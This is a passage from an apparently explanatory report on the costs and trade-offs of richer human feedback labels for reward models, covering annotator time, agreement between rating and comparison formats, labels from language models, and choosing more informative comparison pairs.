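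The study compared interfaces, not kinds of feedback, and eight of its ten participants had never labelled data before. Still, it shows that effort can change while time stays the same, so we can't conclude from the 9% figure for span marks that marking is only 9% more tiring. The study also suggests that a long list of checkboxes is burdensome partly because annotators have to remember what each one means, and that a better form can reduce this burden.

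Some richer labels may be easier to give than a plain choice. To choose between A and B, an annotator has to weigh the itemised list against the advice about the rent, but they can mark the bad sentence without weighing the two. A useful study would have the same annotators work full shifts with different forms, and record how tired they felt and how often they gave the same answer when shown an item again.

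### What disagreement adds to the bill

Low agreement adds to annotation time when developers need several people to label each item. Suppose each annotator marks half of the faults in a response, independently of the others. Two annotators together then find 75% of the faults, and three find 88%. With three annotators at 455 seconds each, a pair takes 3.3 times as much annotator time as one person making a plain choice. Most of that increase comes from the extra annotators, since the richer label adds only 9% to each person's time.

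Whether a developer needs that many depends on how they use the marks, since missing marks harm a reward model more than a rewrite.

More detailed labels don't always reduce agreement between annotators. Wu and colleagues' workers agreed more about each kind of fault than about which of two responses was better, which the researchers attribute to the more concrete definitions of faults. The open-ended marks that CH-Wang and colleagues collected had no such definitions and rarely matched.

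### When extra questions disturb the data

Extra questions can make response time useless as a sign of preference strength, as Kaufmann and colleagues suspect happened in MultiPref. Suppose the time annotators take to choose between responses has a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the time they take on the other questions varies independently with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. The total time then has a correlation of only 0.45 with the time spent choosing. Developers can avoid this by recording when the annotator makes the choice and showing the other questions afterwards.

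Two kinds of judgement are harder to combine when they contradict each other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid 13 crowdworkers to rate single responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 to compare the same responses in pairs, with a tie option. They checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison in 500 pairs. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Chance alone would give 33%, given how often each format produced ties and wins.

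The formats conflict less than the headline figure suggests. They picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

Many of the contradictions between ratings and comparisons may also be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, they gave half a point if only one side called a tie, and the average was 62.7%. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of the time. These two figures somewhat understate the effect of format, because the 62.7% comes from matching one person against a majority of three, while the 63.1% pools several people on both sides and should be less noisy. So the format probably has some effect, but the study can't show that it causes most of the contradictions.

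The format people use to judge responses can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both made by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the results against a fixed set of answers. When people compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

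The researchers see a bias towards whichever format the training used. The evidence for half of that claim is weak, since a lead of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. The training sets also differed in size, with 46,500 comparisons and 24,600 ratings. But a developer who trains and tests only with comparisons could still overestimate how much users' ratings would improve.

Having the same person give both answers reduces the contradictions, as in HelpSteer2, but the second answer then adds less information.

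### Leaving the extra label to a language model

A person could make the choice and leave the reasons, marks or strength to a language model. Three estimates put the saving at a factor of ten or more:

- Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that preference labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.
- Bansal and colleagues paid GPT-3.5 about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison, and paid people about 17 cents per label.
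- In *MINT*, feedback from GPT-4 cost about 7% as much as feedback from people, and was as helpful to the models that received it.

All three are based on models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to current prices.

A model's label costs a tenth as much as a human choice, so it adds about 10% to the cost of each pair. Marking long responses that a person is already reading adds 9% in annotator time, so a model's label is no cheaper there. It is much cheaper for short texts, where human highlighting added 87%. On cost alone, it therefore makes sense to use human marks for long responses and model labels for short ones.

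Cheap labels are only worth buying if they add information. Lee and colleagues trained some models on preferences from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and others on preferences from people. Judges liked their responses about equally, choosing those from the model trained on machine labels in 50% of comparisons for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Training on machine labels also produced harmless replies more often, 88% of the time against 76%. But combining both kinds of label was no better than using the human ones alone. If a model mostly repeats what people's choices already contain, its label isn't worth adding even at a tenth of the price of a human one. Lee and colleagues tested only plain preferences, though, and a reason or a mark may contain information that a choice doesn't.

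A language model can also give a more detailed label with little extra work. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that PaLM 2 assigned to each answer, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, and trained the reward model on those. PaLM 2's choices matched people's more often when they asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing. They had to ask about every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce its bias towards the response in one position.

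Ratings and comparisons still contradict each other when models replace human annotators. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs, and GPT-4's on about half. Models are also a poor source of labels that describe the annotator, such as ties, because a model's output can't show whether a particular annotator was indifferent or would have accepted either response. Models are better suited to labelling faults that anyone can check against a source.

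As a compromise, a model can propose marks for a person to confirm. This saves time, but people may accept wrong marks. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues accepted some of the fake ones.

### Spending the time on better pairs

Annotators could also spend the extra time that richer labels take on plain choices between more informative pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested several ways of choosing which pairs to compare, using a simulation of 100 items with hidden true values. The best method works in rounds, like a chess tournament, and favours pairs whose result is hardest to predict. It measures this by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins, so the value is highest at p = 0.5.

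This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. By that standard, a plain label on a well-chosen pair was worth about seven on random pairs. That is far more than any richer label in the timing studies has to be worth to make up for the extra time it takes.

The figure won't apply unchanged to language models. Each item in the simulation took part in up to 50 comparisons, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually appears in one. Annotators also have to wait between rounds while the program chooses the next pairs. The simulation assumed that every comparison took the same effort, but the pairs with the least predictable results are often the hardest for people to judge. Annotators would also most often want to call a tie on those pairs.
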